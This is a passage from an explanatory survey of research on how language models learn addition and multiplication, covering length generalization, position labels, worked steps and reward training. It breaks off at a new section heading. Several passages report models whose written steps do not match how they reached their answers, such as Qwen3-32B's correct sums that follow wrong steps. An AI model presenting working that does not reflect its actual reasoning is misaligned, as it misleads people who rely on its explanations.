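|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.67 | 15.85 | 0.00 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.60 | 13.60 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Lucie-7B added numbers of up to 30 digits almost perfectly, but usually failed on numbers one or two digits longer. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, got 94 per cent of sums right within that range and 0.1 per cent right on longer numbers. The other two models, GPT-2 small and OPT-125M, got only 30 and 36 per cent right even within the range, so we can learn little from their scores of zero outside it.

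The same pattern appears in Mamba, a network that isn't a transformer. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports that Mamba learned five-digit addition perfectly when trained to give the answer directly, but had little or no success with longer numbers. Writing the answer from the lowest digit up made no difference.

### What 50,000 examples can cover

There are a million whole numbers from 0 to 999,999, so there are 10¹² possible sums of two of them. The 50,000 training examples cover at most 1 in 20 million of these. If the 2,000 test sums are drawn at random from all 10¹², the expected number that also appeared in training is only 0.0001.

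Test sums are more likely to repeat training sums if the number of digits is drawn first, because one-digit numbers then come up as often as six-digit ones. By a rough calculation, about a tenth of the test sums would then have appeared in training, counting a + b and b + a as the same sum. SmolLM got nearly 95 per cent right, so it must have computed most of its answers.

The training set looks much more complete if we count columns. Fifty thousand six-digit sums contain 300,000 columns, and a column has only 200 possible cases, so each case appears 1,500 times on average. The model has seen every fact the school method needs, but the examples don't show that the same facts hold in a seventh column.

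So, Lee and No studied how networks combine memory and rules in a task outside arithmetic. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), they trained small transformers to fill in tables that score how well two strings of letters match. They attached four random binary digits to each answer, and the network could only memorise these digits. With large training sets, the network learned to fill in the tables before it had memorised the much shorter random part. A rule that explains many examples can be easier to learn than the examples are to memorise, even if the network learns the rule only for inputs of one size.

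### Easier ways to read a number

Perhaps the models could add longer numbers but had trouble reading them. Barman and colleagues tried to make reading easier in three ways.

For the three smallest models, they replaced each number in the text with a special token and gave the network the digits already sorted into columns. A separate component then wrote the answer from the lowest digit up. For the larger models, they kept the ordinary text and added numerical features to it. These features place each number on a series of circles, one for each power of ten. The number 367 is seven tenths of the way round the circle for 10 and 67 hundredths of the way round the circle for 100, so the network can read off the last digits directly. They also trained these models so that quantities such as the carries would be easy to read from their internal states.

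On Qwen3-0.6B, they also tried labels that mark each digit's place in its number, in the style of the Abacus embeddings described below.

| Model | Help with reading | Up to *n* digits (% right) | *n*+1 to *n*+2 digits | *n*+3 to *n*+4 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | Digits sorted into columns | 99.30 | 59.27 | 1.47 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Added features | 97.69 | 26.65 | 0.10 |
| Lucie-7B | Added features | 99.11 | 33.55 | 8.18 |
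| Qwen3-0.6B | Added features | 98.50 | 73.40 | 10.35 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Abacus-style labels | 91.80 | 72.85 | 34.20 |

All three kinds of help raised accuracy, especially just beyond the trained range, but none stopped it from falling on longer numbers. Sorting the digits into columns raised GPT-2 small's accuracy from 30 to 99.5 per cent inside the range. The three models that received sorted columns scored between 58 and 60 per cent just outside the range and about 1.4 per cent further beyond it. Such similar scores from different networks suggest that the added components limited accuracy. Each column had its own position code, and a model trained on six-digit numbers had never received a seventh column of digits as input.

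#### Abacus labels

In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), McLeish, Bansal and colleagues argued that transformers struggle with arithmetic mainly because they lose track of each digit's position. Their Abacus embeddings label each digit by its position within its own number. The researchers write numbers with the ones digit first, so 367 + 238 becomes 763 + 832. The digits in each number are then labelled 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, and the network can identify the tens digits, 6 and 3, by their shared label, 2.

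Training on twenty-digit numbers would ordinarily never include the label 21, so McLeish and colleagues started the labels at a random point between 1 and 100. The columns might be labelled 1, 2 and 3 in one batch of sums, and 41, 42 and 43 in another. The network then learns to use high labels without training on long numbers.

The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 20 million sums of up to twenty digits. After two further changes, running the same layers repeatedly and feeding the input in again at each layer, the best model reached 99 per cent on sums of up to a hundred digits. The models could handle some sums of up to 120 digits. We would expect them to stop at about that length, because a twenty-digit number whose labels start at 100 ends at 119, and its sum may need label 120. The method still has a limited range, but that range is six times the length of the training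 numbers.

Qwen3-0.6B did much worse with similar labels, but it trained on 50,000 sums instead of 20 million and had already learned to read numbers without them, so its 34 per cent is a poor guide to what position labels can do. Barman and colleagues count the gain as a positive result and note that the labels only line up the digits and contain no instructions for carrying, which the network has to learn.

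*Number Cookbook* (2024) reports less success adding such aids to an existing model. Ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of number tasks greatly improved Llama-3.1-8B, which matched or beat GPT-4o on some of them. But changing the model's position codes, tokenizer or number format during fine-tuning disrupted what it already knew and made it substantially worse. Barman and colleagues trained every weight of a much smaller model on addition alone, which may have given it more opportunity to adapt. A developer trying to repair a general-purpose model faces a situation closer to the one in *Number Cookbook*.

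### What a probe could read

Barman and colleagues also probed the internal state of the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B just before it started to answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, the probe identified the last digit of the first number 87 per cent of the time and the last digit of the second 98 per cent of the time. It identified the last digit of the sum only 12.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. With the added features, this rose to 84.8 per cent, yet the model still got only 0.10 per cent of sums right when the numbers were three or four digits beyond its training range.

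They conclude that a good internal representation of numbers isn't enough for following a rule. That conclusion is sound, but the probe doesn't show why the longer sums failed. It used only numbers below 1,000, well inside the trained range of 15 digits, so the model may still represent long numbers badly. The low figure of 12.7 per cent is also weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because a model that writes the highest digit first doesn't need the last digit yet, and this one got 94 per cent of sums right inside its range.

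### Stating the rule in the prompt

A model that has not learned the rule from examples might still follow it if someone writes it out. Barman and colleagues gave released models, without fine-tuning them, a procedure that keeps track of what remains of each number, the carry, and the answer so far. Each step adds the last digits and the carry, writes a digit of the answer, and removes the digits it has used.

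| Step | Remaining numbers | Carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 367 and 238 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 36 and 23 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | 1 | 05 |
| 3 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 605 |

The models had to write out every step and then the sum. Qwen3-32B, with its separate reasoning mode switched off, got 90 of 100 sums right at five digits and 39 of 100 at 35 digits. Llama-3.1-70B got 82 right at five digits and none at 35.

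Many of the correct answers did not come from the written steps. By the main count, Qwen3-32B followed the rule throughout in only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums. That figure is uncertain because, according to an appendix to the paper, there were no correct executions even under more lenient marking. Across all lengths, the model removed the used digits correctly more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but it got the carry right in only 49 per cent of steps and the new digit of the answer in 14 per cent. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a zero at every step, which would give 100,000, but its final answer was the correct 96,460.

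Qwen3-32B must therefore have worked out most of its sums another way, probably the way it adds without instructions. Stating the rule still helped it with long numbers. At 35 digits it got 39 per cent right with the rule, 26 per cent when it answered directly and 14 per cent when it worked step by step in its own way. Copying out the shrinking numbers may have helped it keep its place, even though the carries beside them were wrong. The other models nearly always did worse with the rule than with the better of the other two methods.

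A related experiment tested separately whether a model knows what to calculate and whether it can do the calculation. In one word problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The general formula for her daily earnings is (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of 214 such problems. When it applied each of these formulas to a new story with ordinary quantities, it got 181 of the 191 right. When the largest quantity had 13 digits, it got only 90 right. The formulas had not changed, so the model was mostly failing at the arithmetic.

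A model can do single calculations well and still fail when it has to combine them. Llama-3.1-8B got 99.6 per cent of simple one-step calculations right, but only 27.5 per cent of problems that combined up to five of them when it had to give the final number at once.

### Partial products and digit shortcuts

Long multiplication adds partial products. For 27 × 43, we work out 27 × 3 = 81 and 27 × 40 = 1,080, then add them to get 1,161. Deng, Li and colleagues asked in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2026) whether models fine-tuned on multiplication do anything similar.

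Researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on two-digit multiplications and checked whether the models got better at the partial products. They also did the reverse, training the models on partial products and testing them on whole multiplications. Because there are several ways to multiply, they used partial products from four methods, including the grid method, which splits both numbers into tens and units, and the Egyptian method, which keeps doubling one of the numbers.

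| Source of the parts | Change on parts after training on products (Gemma, Llama) | Change on products after training on parts (Gemma, Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| School method | +4.1, +40.6 points | −6.1, −3.7 points |
| Grid method | +6.8, +40.8 | −10.7, −0.2 |
| Egyptian method | +3.6, +29.6 | −9.6, −2.7 |
| Repeated addition | −29.0, −59.0 | −20.3, −0.9 |

Fine-tuning on whole products made the models better at most of the partial products, but they never improved at whole products after fine-tuning on the partial ones. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models do not use partial products to multiply. They explain the gains on partial products by noting that a partial product such as 7 × 43 is part of 27 × 43.

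This is suggestive evidence, but training on one narrow task often damages performance on another for reasons unrelated to the method the model uses. Yan and colleagues' model, for example, could no longer do ordinary addition after supervised training on letters. Also, a pupil who has practised only 7 × 43 and 20 × 43 still has to learn to add the results. Altering a partial product inside the network would be a more direct test.

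#### Easy ends and a hard middle

Deng and colleagues propose that the models learn shortcuts for separate digits of the answer, starting with those that need the fewest digits of the question. The last digit of 27 × 43 depends only on 7 × 3 = 21, so it is 1. The leading digits of the two numbers, 2 and 4, give the answer's rough size, since 20 × 40 is 800. The tens digit needs all four digits, because it depends on 7 × 4, 2 × 3 and the 2 carried from 21. These add up to 36, so the tens digit is 6.

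To measure a shortcut's accuracy, the researchers kept a few digits of each number, replaced the rest with zeros, and counted how often the resulting product had the right digit in a given place. Shortcuts that use few digits work well at the ends of the answer and badly in the middle. The fine-tuned models showed the same pattern. When multiplying three- to five-digit numbers, they got the first and last digits right more than 95 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to about 10 per cent in the middle of the longer products. Increasing the training set from 6,480 to 64,800 examples did not remove the dip.

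Lower accuracy on the middle digits doesn't prove that the models use shortcuts. When we multiply two five-digit numbers by the school method, the last column contains one product of two digits and the middle column contains five, so a person who sometimes slips would also make the most mistakes in the middle. But on the middle digits of the longest products, the models scored 10 per cent, the same as guessing, so they had apparently learned almost nothing about those digits. This also fits Bolton and colleagues' finding that wrong products tend to be close to the right size and that some models keep partial information about the last two digits.

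Deng and colleagues also trained the models on false multiplication, in which every product is 2, 4 or 8 times the correct value, so 13 × 10 might be 520. The models learned these rules about as well as the true one, with differences of less than four points. They take this as a sign that the models learn mappings between symbols, though a model could also get these answers by multiplying correctly and then scaling the result.

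### Position and addition

To add numbers longer than those in its training data, a model must locate digits at positions it never had to use in training. It could fail at this even if it can add digits and carry correctly, and several experiments suggest that this happens.

In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained a tiny transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in the form 49+07=056. These sums include all 200 column cases. The model got 92 per cent right. When Shintani added one more leading zero to each number, as in 049+007=0056, the model got 0.08 per cent right. The numbers and carries were the same, so only the layout can explain the difference.

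Training on both layouts raised the score on the new one to 44 per cent, but the model still got no ordinary three-digit sums right, so position was not the only obstacle. In a sum of two-digit numbers, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1, and the model had learned to treat that place as a signal for a carry. In 241 + 320, the hundreds digit should be 5. Examples aimed at this fault helped a little, while the same amount of extra practice on familiar sums did not. After several more rounds of targeted training, a slightly larger version got 82 per cent of the hardest three-digit sums right.

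In one version of the experiment in *To Infinity and Beyond*, Mamba did no addition and only had to copy the two numbers into a command for a calculator. It did this perfectly with five digits but again had little or no success with longer numbers. Copying may be harder for Mamba than for a transformer, because Mamba compresses what it reads into a memory of fixed size. But large transformers also have trouble finding digits in long numbers. In *Number Cookbook*, GPT-4o was asked for a particular digit of a long number and was right only about 20 per cent of the time in the longest range, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

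One way to avoid the problem of extra length is to test the model on sums left out from inside the trained range. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but held back the 441 sums, out of 10,000, in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. Accuracy dropped sharply on those sums, whereas the model got every held-back sum right when they were chosen at random. Length cannot explain the drop, because the held-back sums were no longer than the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model relies on similar cases it has seen.

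However, the square removes more than neighbouring cases. It contains every sum with a 4 or a 5 in the tens place of both numbers, so the training data never includes 4 + 5 in the tens column, although it often includes 4 + 5 in the units. A person uses the same addition table for every column, but a network that learns each column separately would fail inside the square, and would also fail at a seventh column after training on six. GPT-2's irregular tokenizer complicates this further, because when 45 is a single token, the input doesn't separate the tens from the units.

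The objection about position therefore changes the explanation of the failure more than the conclusion that the model's method has a limited range. Lining up digits is part of adding, so a method that can do it only for thirty places is limited however well the model carries. But if position is the main fault, better position codes should extend the range more than extra practice with carries, and the results of McLeish and colleagues support this.

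### The size of the models

The largest model in the addition experiment had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Those models may learn more from the same examples, but nobody outside the companies can fine-tune all their weights to find out. Within the experiment, size made little difference to the drop in accuracy. Lucie-7B has about fifty times as many parameters as SmolLM-135M, and both lost more than three quarters of their accuracy within two digits of the limit.

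Small networks can represent addition. The five-parameter adder in *Infinity Machine* is accurate on ten-digit sums, though its position code repeats every 11 places, which probably ties it to numbers of that length. Training can also find methods that work on much longer numbers when the network is designed for the purpose. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes a different architecture, trained on the steps of sums with at most three digits. In several runs, the trained network added 5,000-digit numbers, the longest in the test, although other runs were less successful. The fine-tuned language models had neither that architecture nor worked steps to learn from. Their failure is therefore stronger evidence about ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers than about what neural networks can learn in general.

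### Sudden collapse and gradual decline

People who can add still make mistakes in long sums when they have to carry, so a low score on 34-digit numbers may not show that a model doesn't understand addition. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a child who understands addition never answers 5 to 2 + 2, and that a model making such errors is "completely failing to understand addition". This standard is too strict for long sums, because most people remember 2 + 2 without calculating it. The useful question is whether the fine-tuned models make the same kinds of mistakes as people who can add.

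Suppose SmolLM's errors are independent and equally likely in every column. If it gets 94.67 per cent of six-digit sums right, its chance of getting each column right is the sixth root of 0.9467, or about 99.1 per cent. It should then get about 93 per cent of seven- or eight-digit sums right.

Raju and Netrapalli found that a constant rate fits the errors of large models poorly, because errors at different places in an answer are related. Their own formula makes accuracy fall faster. If there are two main directions in which the network's internal state can go wrong, the formula reduces to

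accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)),

where *c* is the length of the task and *r* measures the noise. We can choose *r* to match each model's score inside its range, treating that as its score at the longest trained length, and see what the formula predicts further on.

| Model and length | Constant slips (% right) | Accumulating noise | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, 7 to 8 digits | 93 | 85 | 16 |
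| SmolLM-135M, 9 to 10 digits | 92 | 69 | 0 |
| Lucie-7B, 31 to 32 digits | 99 | 98 | 14 |
| Lucie-7B, 33 to 34 digits | 98 | 97 | 2 |

These predictions are rough because Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on much larger models that wrote out their reasoning. But neither kind of slip would produce scores close to those observed. Scores also dropped immediately after the longest numbers in training, at seven digits for SmolLM and 31 for Lucie, and a person would have no reason to tire at exactly that point.

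Models with no known training limit on length often decline more slowly. In *Number Cookbook*, GPT-4o's accuracy on whole-number addition fell from nearly 100 per cent on the shortest numbers to about 80, 40 and 15 per cent in successively longer ranges. Qwen3-32B lost its accuracy over thirty digits when it had the rule in its prompt. A slow decline could mean that the model carries out a general procedure unreliably, but a mixture of methods with different limits could produce the same curve.

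A method that works only within a limited range may still be a useful fix for a developer. Invoices, for example, rarely contain numbers with more than thirty digits, and Lucie-7B correctly adds numbers in that range that it wasn't trained on. But someone who tested it only on numbers of up to thirty digits would see a score of 98.6 per cent and could easily miss the limit and conclude that it knows how to add.

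## Training on worked steps and by reward

A model fine-tuned on questions and answers has to find its own method, which usually fails on numbers slightly longer than those in its training. A developer can instead train the model on worked solutions, which spell out the method, or let the model produce its own working and reward it when the answer is right. These two kinds of training provide the best evidence that later training can teach a model a way to calculate. With worked steps, a network that got almost no four-digit products right learned to get all of them right, and some small networks have learned procedures that provably work for numbers of any length.

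### One small operation at a time

A model that answers 27 × 43 immediately has to compute the tens digit in a single forward pass. Longer numbers need more operations, but the number of layers stays the same. Writing out the steps spreads the work over many passes.

| Step | What the model writes | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 3 = 21, write 1, carry 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 × 3 + 2 = 8 | 81 |
| 3 | 7 × 4 = 28, write 8, carry 2 | 8 |
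| 4 | 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, then add a zero because the 4 stands for 40 | 1,080 |
| 5 | Units of 81 + 1,080: 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Tens: 8 + 8 = 16, write 6, carry 1 | 61 |
| 7 | Hundreds: 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 161 |
| 8 | Thousands: 0 + 1 = 1 | 1,161 |

No step needs more than two digits and a carry. Longer numbers take more steps, but the steps get no harder, except that the model has to find the right digits in a longer text. Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, treat finding a digit as a separate skill. They first train Llama 3.2 3B on four exercises: multiplying two digits, adding a carry, picking out the digit at a given place, and attaching a digit to the left of a number. They then combine these exercises into whole multiplications. In the worked steps for 5847 × 2, the model writes "digit 1 of 5847 is 7" before it multiplies anything.

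In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues proposed that language models write intermediate results on a "scratchpad". Researchers have since combined scratchpads with new number formats and position codes. According to *Differentiable Exact Learning*, these methods let transformers handle numbers two to seven times as long as those in training, but accuracy falls quickly beyond that. This is much better than plain fine-tuning, though the range is still limited.

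### Taking the steps away

A model that can multiply only by writing out every step may be following a procedure it hasn't internalized. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied a training method that gradually removes the written steps. At first, each example included the partial products and running sums, so 27 × 43 would come with 81, 1,080 and 1,161. After each pass through the training data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer remained. The network had to do the missing steps internally.

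They trained small transformers from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, writing the lowest digit first.

| Training | Layers | Whole products right |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 2 | Under 1% |
| Questions and answers | 12 | Under 1% |
| Worked steps, gradually removed | 2 | 100% |
| Questions and answers, with running totals as an extra target | 2 | 99% |

The training set covered about one in a thousand of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so the network that scored 100 per cent on 1,000 new products must have been calculating. The network trained on questions and answers got about 81 per cent of individual digits right but hardly ever a whole product.

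The explanation that Bai and colleagues offer is that ordinary training never teaches the network to combine digits that are far apart. Suppose we number the places from the right, starting at 0, and call the digits of the two numbers *a*₀, *a*₁, … and *b*₀, *b*₁, …. The total for place *k* is

*t*ₖ = (the sum of all *a*ᵢ × *b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*) + the carry from place *k* − 1.

The last digit of the total *t*ₖ goes into the answer, and the remaining digits are the next carry. For 27 × 43 the totals are 21, 36, 11 and 1, which give the digits 1, 6, 1 and 1, from right to left. With four-digit numbers, place 3 adds up four products of digits, and the carry into it depends on six more.

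The network trained on questions and answers learned the two lowest digits and the highest one almost at once, later learned the third-lowest, and never learned the four in between. When the researchers changed the digits of a question one at a time, the network's predictions for the middle digits did not respond to all the digits they should depend on. Bai and colleagues conclude that training got stuck at an easy partial solution, from which no small adjustment led to the full method.

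They tested this by adding a second training target. Besides the answer, the network had to predict each total *t*ₖ from its internal state, and its accuracy rose to 99 per cent without any written steps. A two-layer network can therefore implement the method, and whether it learns to do so depends on its training. But the totals are intermediate results, so both successful networks learned from worked steps in some form.

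The experiment used only four-digit numbers, so the method may not work for other lengths. Model size may also matter more than the comparison of two and twelve layers suggests, because Bai and colleagues cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95 per cent accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Is distance the obstacle?

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, March 2026) rejects this explanation. Wei argues that the long distances come from writing the numbers in a row, not from multiplication itself, because a child doing long multiplication looks at only a few neighbouring digits at a time.

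Wei's alternative uses binary numbers and a grid, with a row for each bit of one number and a column for each bit of the other. A cell contains 1 if both its row's bit and its column's bit are 1, and 0 otherwise. At each step, the contents move diagonally towards the first column, where bits with the same place value collect, and carries pass from each cell to the next. For 5 × 7, the first column holds 35 in binary after six steps.

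A neural cellular automaton with 321 parameters learned this rule. This kind of network repeatedly applies one small rule to every cell and its immediate neighbours. Wei trained it on numbers of two to six bits, and it multiplied every tested pair correctly up to 4,096 bits, or about 1,230 decimal digits.

This refutes the claim that multiplication itself requires a network to connect distant digits. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that a transformer must connect them when it reads two numbers in a row and answers immediately, as a language model does. Wei's layout also does part of the multiplication by forming and arranging all the bit products before the network starts.

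Wei also gave the same grid to five other networks, including transformers and Mamba. All of them learned the single step perfectly but failed on larger grids when they had to repeat it. Success therefore required both placing the digits close together and learning a rule that worked the same way on a grid of any size, which the transformer's attention did not do. Wei's training examples supplied intermediate results (the correct next state of the grid), as did those in the successful runs of Bai and colleagues.

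### From three digits to five thousand

*Differentiable Exact Learning* has the most extreme results. Its networks are small controllers that move around an unlimited grid of symbols. At each step, the controller reads one cell, writes a symbol, and then moves one cell or stops. An expert program carries out the school method on the same grid, and the controller learns from a record of what the expert read, wrote and did next. The record leaves out the expert's internal state, such as whether it is holding a carry, so the controller must learn what to remember.

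For decimal addition, the best controllers needed only 250 such records to generalize from three digits to 5,000. For multiplication, the best controllers trained on 10,000 records with numbers of up to five digits and generalized to 1,000 digits. The tests included numbers made of one repeated digit because an earlier network, the Neural GPU, had done well on random binary numbers a hundred times longer than those in its training but failed on long carries. Adding two numbers of 5,000 nines each takes just over 50 million actions, and the successful controllers performed every action correctly.

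The researchers also built controllers by hand to show how little the training data determines. One matches the expert's every action in binary addition for all numbers of up to three digits, and another does so in multiplication for up to five digits. Both controllers stop too early on longer numbers. They are working versions of Kripke's quus, and no amount of data within the trained range could distinguish them from the real procedures.

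Training seldom produced faulty controllers like these. They need 14 and 38 internal states, compared with 11 and 32 for the experts. But even with networks large enough to hold the faulty rules, five of six configurations for each operation passed the longest tests. The training method seems to favour rules that keep working, though the researchers do not know why or how reliably.

They then extracted discrete controllers from trained networks and proved that these controllers correctly add and multiply numbers of any length. Applying the proof to the networks themselves requires further assumptions about the networks' stability, and the researchers support those assumptions with experiments.

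E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every computable function from examples of inputs and outputs alone, whereas records of an expert's actions can make this possible. This helps explain why records of worked steps matter. The theorem concerns all computable functions at once, so it does not rule out learning addition from answers, but it does mean that answers alone are weaker evidence.

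These controllers show that gradient-based training can produce a general procedure, but they are much weaker evidence that it does so in a language model. A controller learns one task from scratch, stores its numbers in an outside memory that grows as needed, and reaches the next digit by moving one cell. A language model must use attention to find that digit among thousands of tokens, and its weights already serve many other purposes.

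### Changing the value of the cards

Writing correct worked solutions takes effort, but reinforcement learning only requires checking the final answer, which is often easy. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in a card game where the player must combine the values of four cards, using each once, to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt states the new values.

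With a 5, a 4, a 7 and a king, a correct answer in training is (7 − 5) × 10 + 4, because the king is worth 10. In the test the king is worth 13, so the player needs a different formula, such as (13 − 5) × (7 − 4).

The researchers gave a Llama 3.2 model with 11 billion parameters some supervised training, then continued with either reinforcement learning or more supervised training, using equal computing power. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate under the new values from 11.5 to 15.0 per cent, while more supervised training lowered it to 3.4 per cent. The direction of the result fits the title, but the model still failed 85 per cent of the time after reinforcement learning. Part of the gain depended on letting the model revise its answers after feedback from a checker. The improvement was about half a point with one check and six points with ten.

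Reinforcement learning also failed without supervised training first, because the original model's answers were too rambling to earn rewards. After too much supervised training, the model kept using the old card values, and reinforcement learning could not correct this.

#### What the replies found

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blamed the unchanging prompt. If every training prompt gives the face cards the value 10, the model can ignore that part of the text. To check, they stated new values in the prompt but marked the answers by the old ones. After training on answers alone, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68 per cent, close to its 71 per cent in the ordinary game. It still did the arithmetic about as well as before, but it ignored the new values.

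They then varied the card values in training, added worked steps, or did both. The table gives Llama's success rates in per cent.

| Training | Face cards worth 10 | Worth 5 | Worth 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers, varied values | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| Worked steps | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| Worked steps, varied values | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| Reward, after a short supervised start | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

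Training with varied card values solved the problem when the face cards were worth 5, but it made little difference in Chu and colleagues' own test, where the cards take values above 10 that the model had not seen in training. Nearly all the improvement on that test came from training on worked steps. The figures therefore support the conclusion that supervised training on worked steps teaches much more than supervised training on answers, which differs somewhat from the paper's emphasis on prompts.

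However, supervised training caught up with training by reward by copying worked steps from another model, Qwen3-8B, which had already learned the game by reinforcement learning. The researchers kept only its correct solutions. For every method, they also reported scores from the stage of training with the best average on these same tests, so all the scores are somewhat higher than a developer could expect.

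The timing of the switch from supervised training to reinforcement learning also matters. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, repeated the card experiment and tested the model throughout. Success with the new card values peaked early in supervised training and then declined, even as the model kept improving at the ordinary game. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss but rarely beat the early peak. It worked only when it started from a middle stretch of supervised training, when the model was getting roughly 40 to 80 per cent of ordinary games right. Outside that stretch, too many attempts received the same reward for it to be a useful training signal.

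Jin and colleagues suggest one reason why reward helps at all. Many hands have several solutions, and supervised training penalizes every formula except the one in the data, whereas training by reward gives credit for any formula that works. The early peak they report is of limited practical use because it doesn't show up in the ordinary training and test scores, so a developer could find it only by testing on changed rules.

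### Rewarding multiplication

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) show the effect of reward more directly in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. They trained GPT-2 networks from scratch on 808,000 products of four-, five- or seven-digit numbers. Only some examples included the full working, and the rest gave just the question and the answer.

When 10 or 25 per cent of the training examples had working, the networks scored close to zero when they always chose the most probable token. Reinforcement learning then quickly raised accuracy to 100 per cent in successful runs, and the answers became longer. In some runs, the networks could already multiply before reinforcement learning, whenever they wrote out the steps. When they chose tokens partly at random, they wrote out the steps about as often as the training data did, and their accuracy had jumped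 to about the share of examples with working.

A simple form of reward training keeps only a network's correct attempts and trains the network on them. Suppose the network tries 10,000 times to multiply two five-digit numbers, and writes out its working in a quarter of the attempts. About 2,500 attempts include working and are correct. In the other 7,500, the network guesses the ten-digit answer, and nearly all of those guesses are wrong. Nearly every example kept for training therefore includes working, and the network soon writes it every time.

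Reward therefore selected a method that the networks had already learned in supervised training. When the numbers had seven digits and only 10 per cent of the examples showed working, none of three networks learned to multiply, even in long answers, so reinforcement learning could not help. Reward may do more in a model with broad pretraining. When Tsilivis and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.2 3B on school word problems, the model kept improving after it had matched the best supervised version, and its solutions no longer resembled the training examples.

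This repair is hard to classify. The reward changed which method the network used and left the answers fully correct, so it did not hide any errors. But the network would presumably go back to guessing if it were later made to answer without writing out its steps.

### Do the written steps do the work?

A model might also write steps that it doesn't use to get its answer. Qwen3-32B did something like this when Barman and colleagues gave it the rule for addition, since many of its correct sums followed incorrect steps. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) studied how small models get from finished working to a final answer. Liu altered the models' written solutions to word problems they had solved, then had the models complete the altered text with an answer.

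The steps kept 68 to 87 per cent of their benefit when their order was changed. The results of changing the numbers, instead of the order, explain why. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Text before the answer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original working | 100 | 99.6 |
| Wrong numbers in the steps, correct result | 100 | 99.1 |
| Correct steps, wrong result | 7.6 | 8.4 |
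| Correct steps, result removed | 39.9 | 18.3 |
| No working | 10.6 | 1.9 |

The models mostly copied the last number that looked like a result, even when the steps contradicted it and the models could sometimes have finished the calculation themselves. Gemma-2-2B relied on the result in a similar way but was more likely to reject a wrong number added at the end. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were also more selective. When Liu added a wrong number at the end, the two smallest models copied it 87 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

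This is a good reason not to take a small model's steps as an explanation of its answer. It is much weaker evidence that the steps are useless, because people also read the result of a long multiplication off the last line. Once 1,161 is written at the bottom, shuffling the lines above doesn't change it. Liu tested only this last stage and makes no claim about whether writing the steps had produced the number. The multiplication networks are better evidence on that point, since they were right when they wrote out the working and nearly always wrong when they did not.

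### The price of one calculation

Leading models also depend on long reasoning for some arithmetic. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from the generation of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 on calculations with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. The models added well even with little or no reasoning. For multiplication, division, powers and standard deviations, none scored above 60 per cent without long reasoning, on a scale that roughly measures how many leading digits are right before the first error. Scores rose with long reasoning, but a single calculation took between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not rule out that some did.

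The lower figure is not obviously wasteful. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers by the school method takes 225 digit products and about as many additions. At ten tokens a step, that is about 4,500 tokens. A model that uses 30,000 is presumably checking its work or starting again.

Kreitner and colleagues call both long reasoning and calculators "crutches" that keep models from learning to calculate internally. The complaint is fair as a point about efficiency, since a model that uses thousands of tokens on one multiplication cannot do many of them in a longer task. But it gives little reason to think the model lacks a method. Levesque let the person in the Summation Room use as much paper as necessary, and few people could multiply 15-digit numbers without paper.

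They propose storing each number in a single token, as the string of bits that computers use for decimals. Small language models trained with this encoding learned to do basic arithmetic almost perfectly in a single step. However, the string has a fixed number of bits, which limits the model's precision.

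## What is found inside models that do arithmetic

Different methods can produce the same answer and even the same written steps. With an open model, researchers can look beyond this output and record the activations, the numbers each part of the network produces during a forward pass. They can also change the activations to see how this affects the answer.

### Finding a circuit

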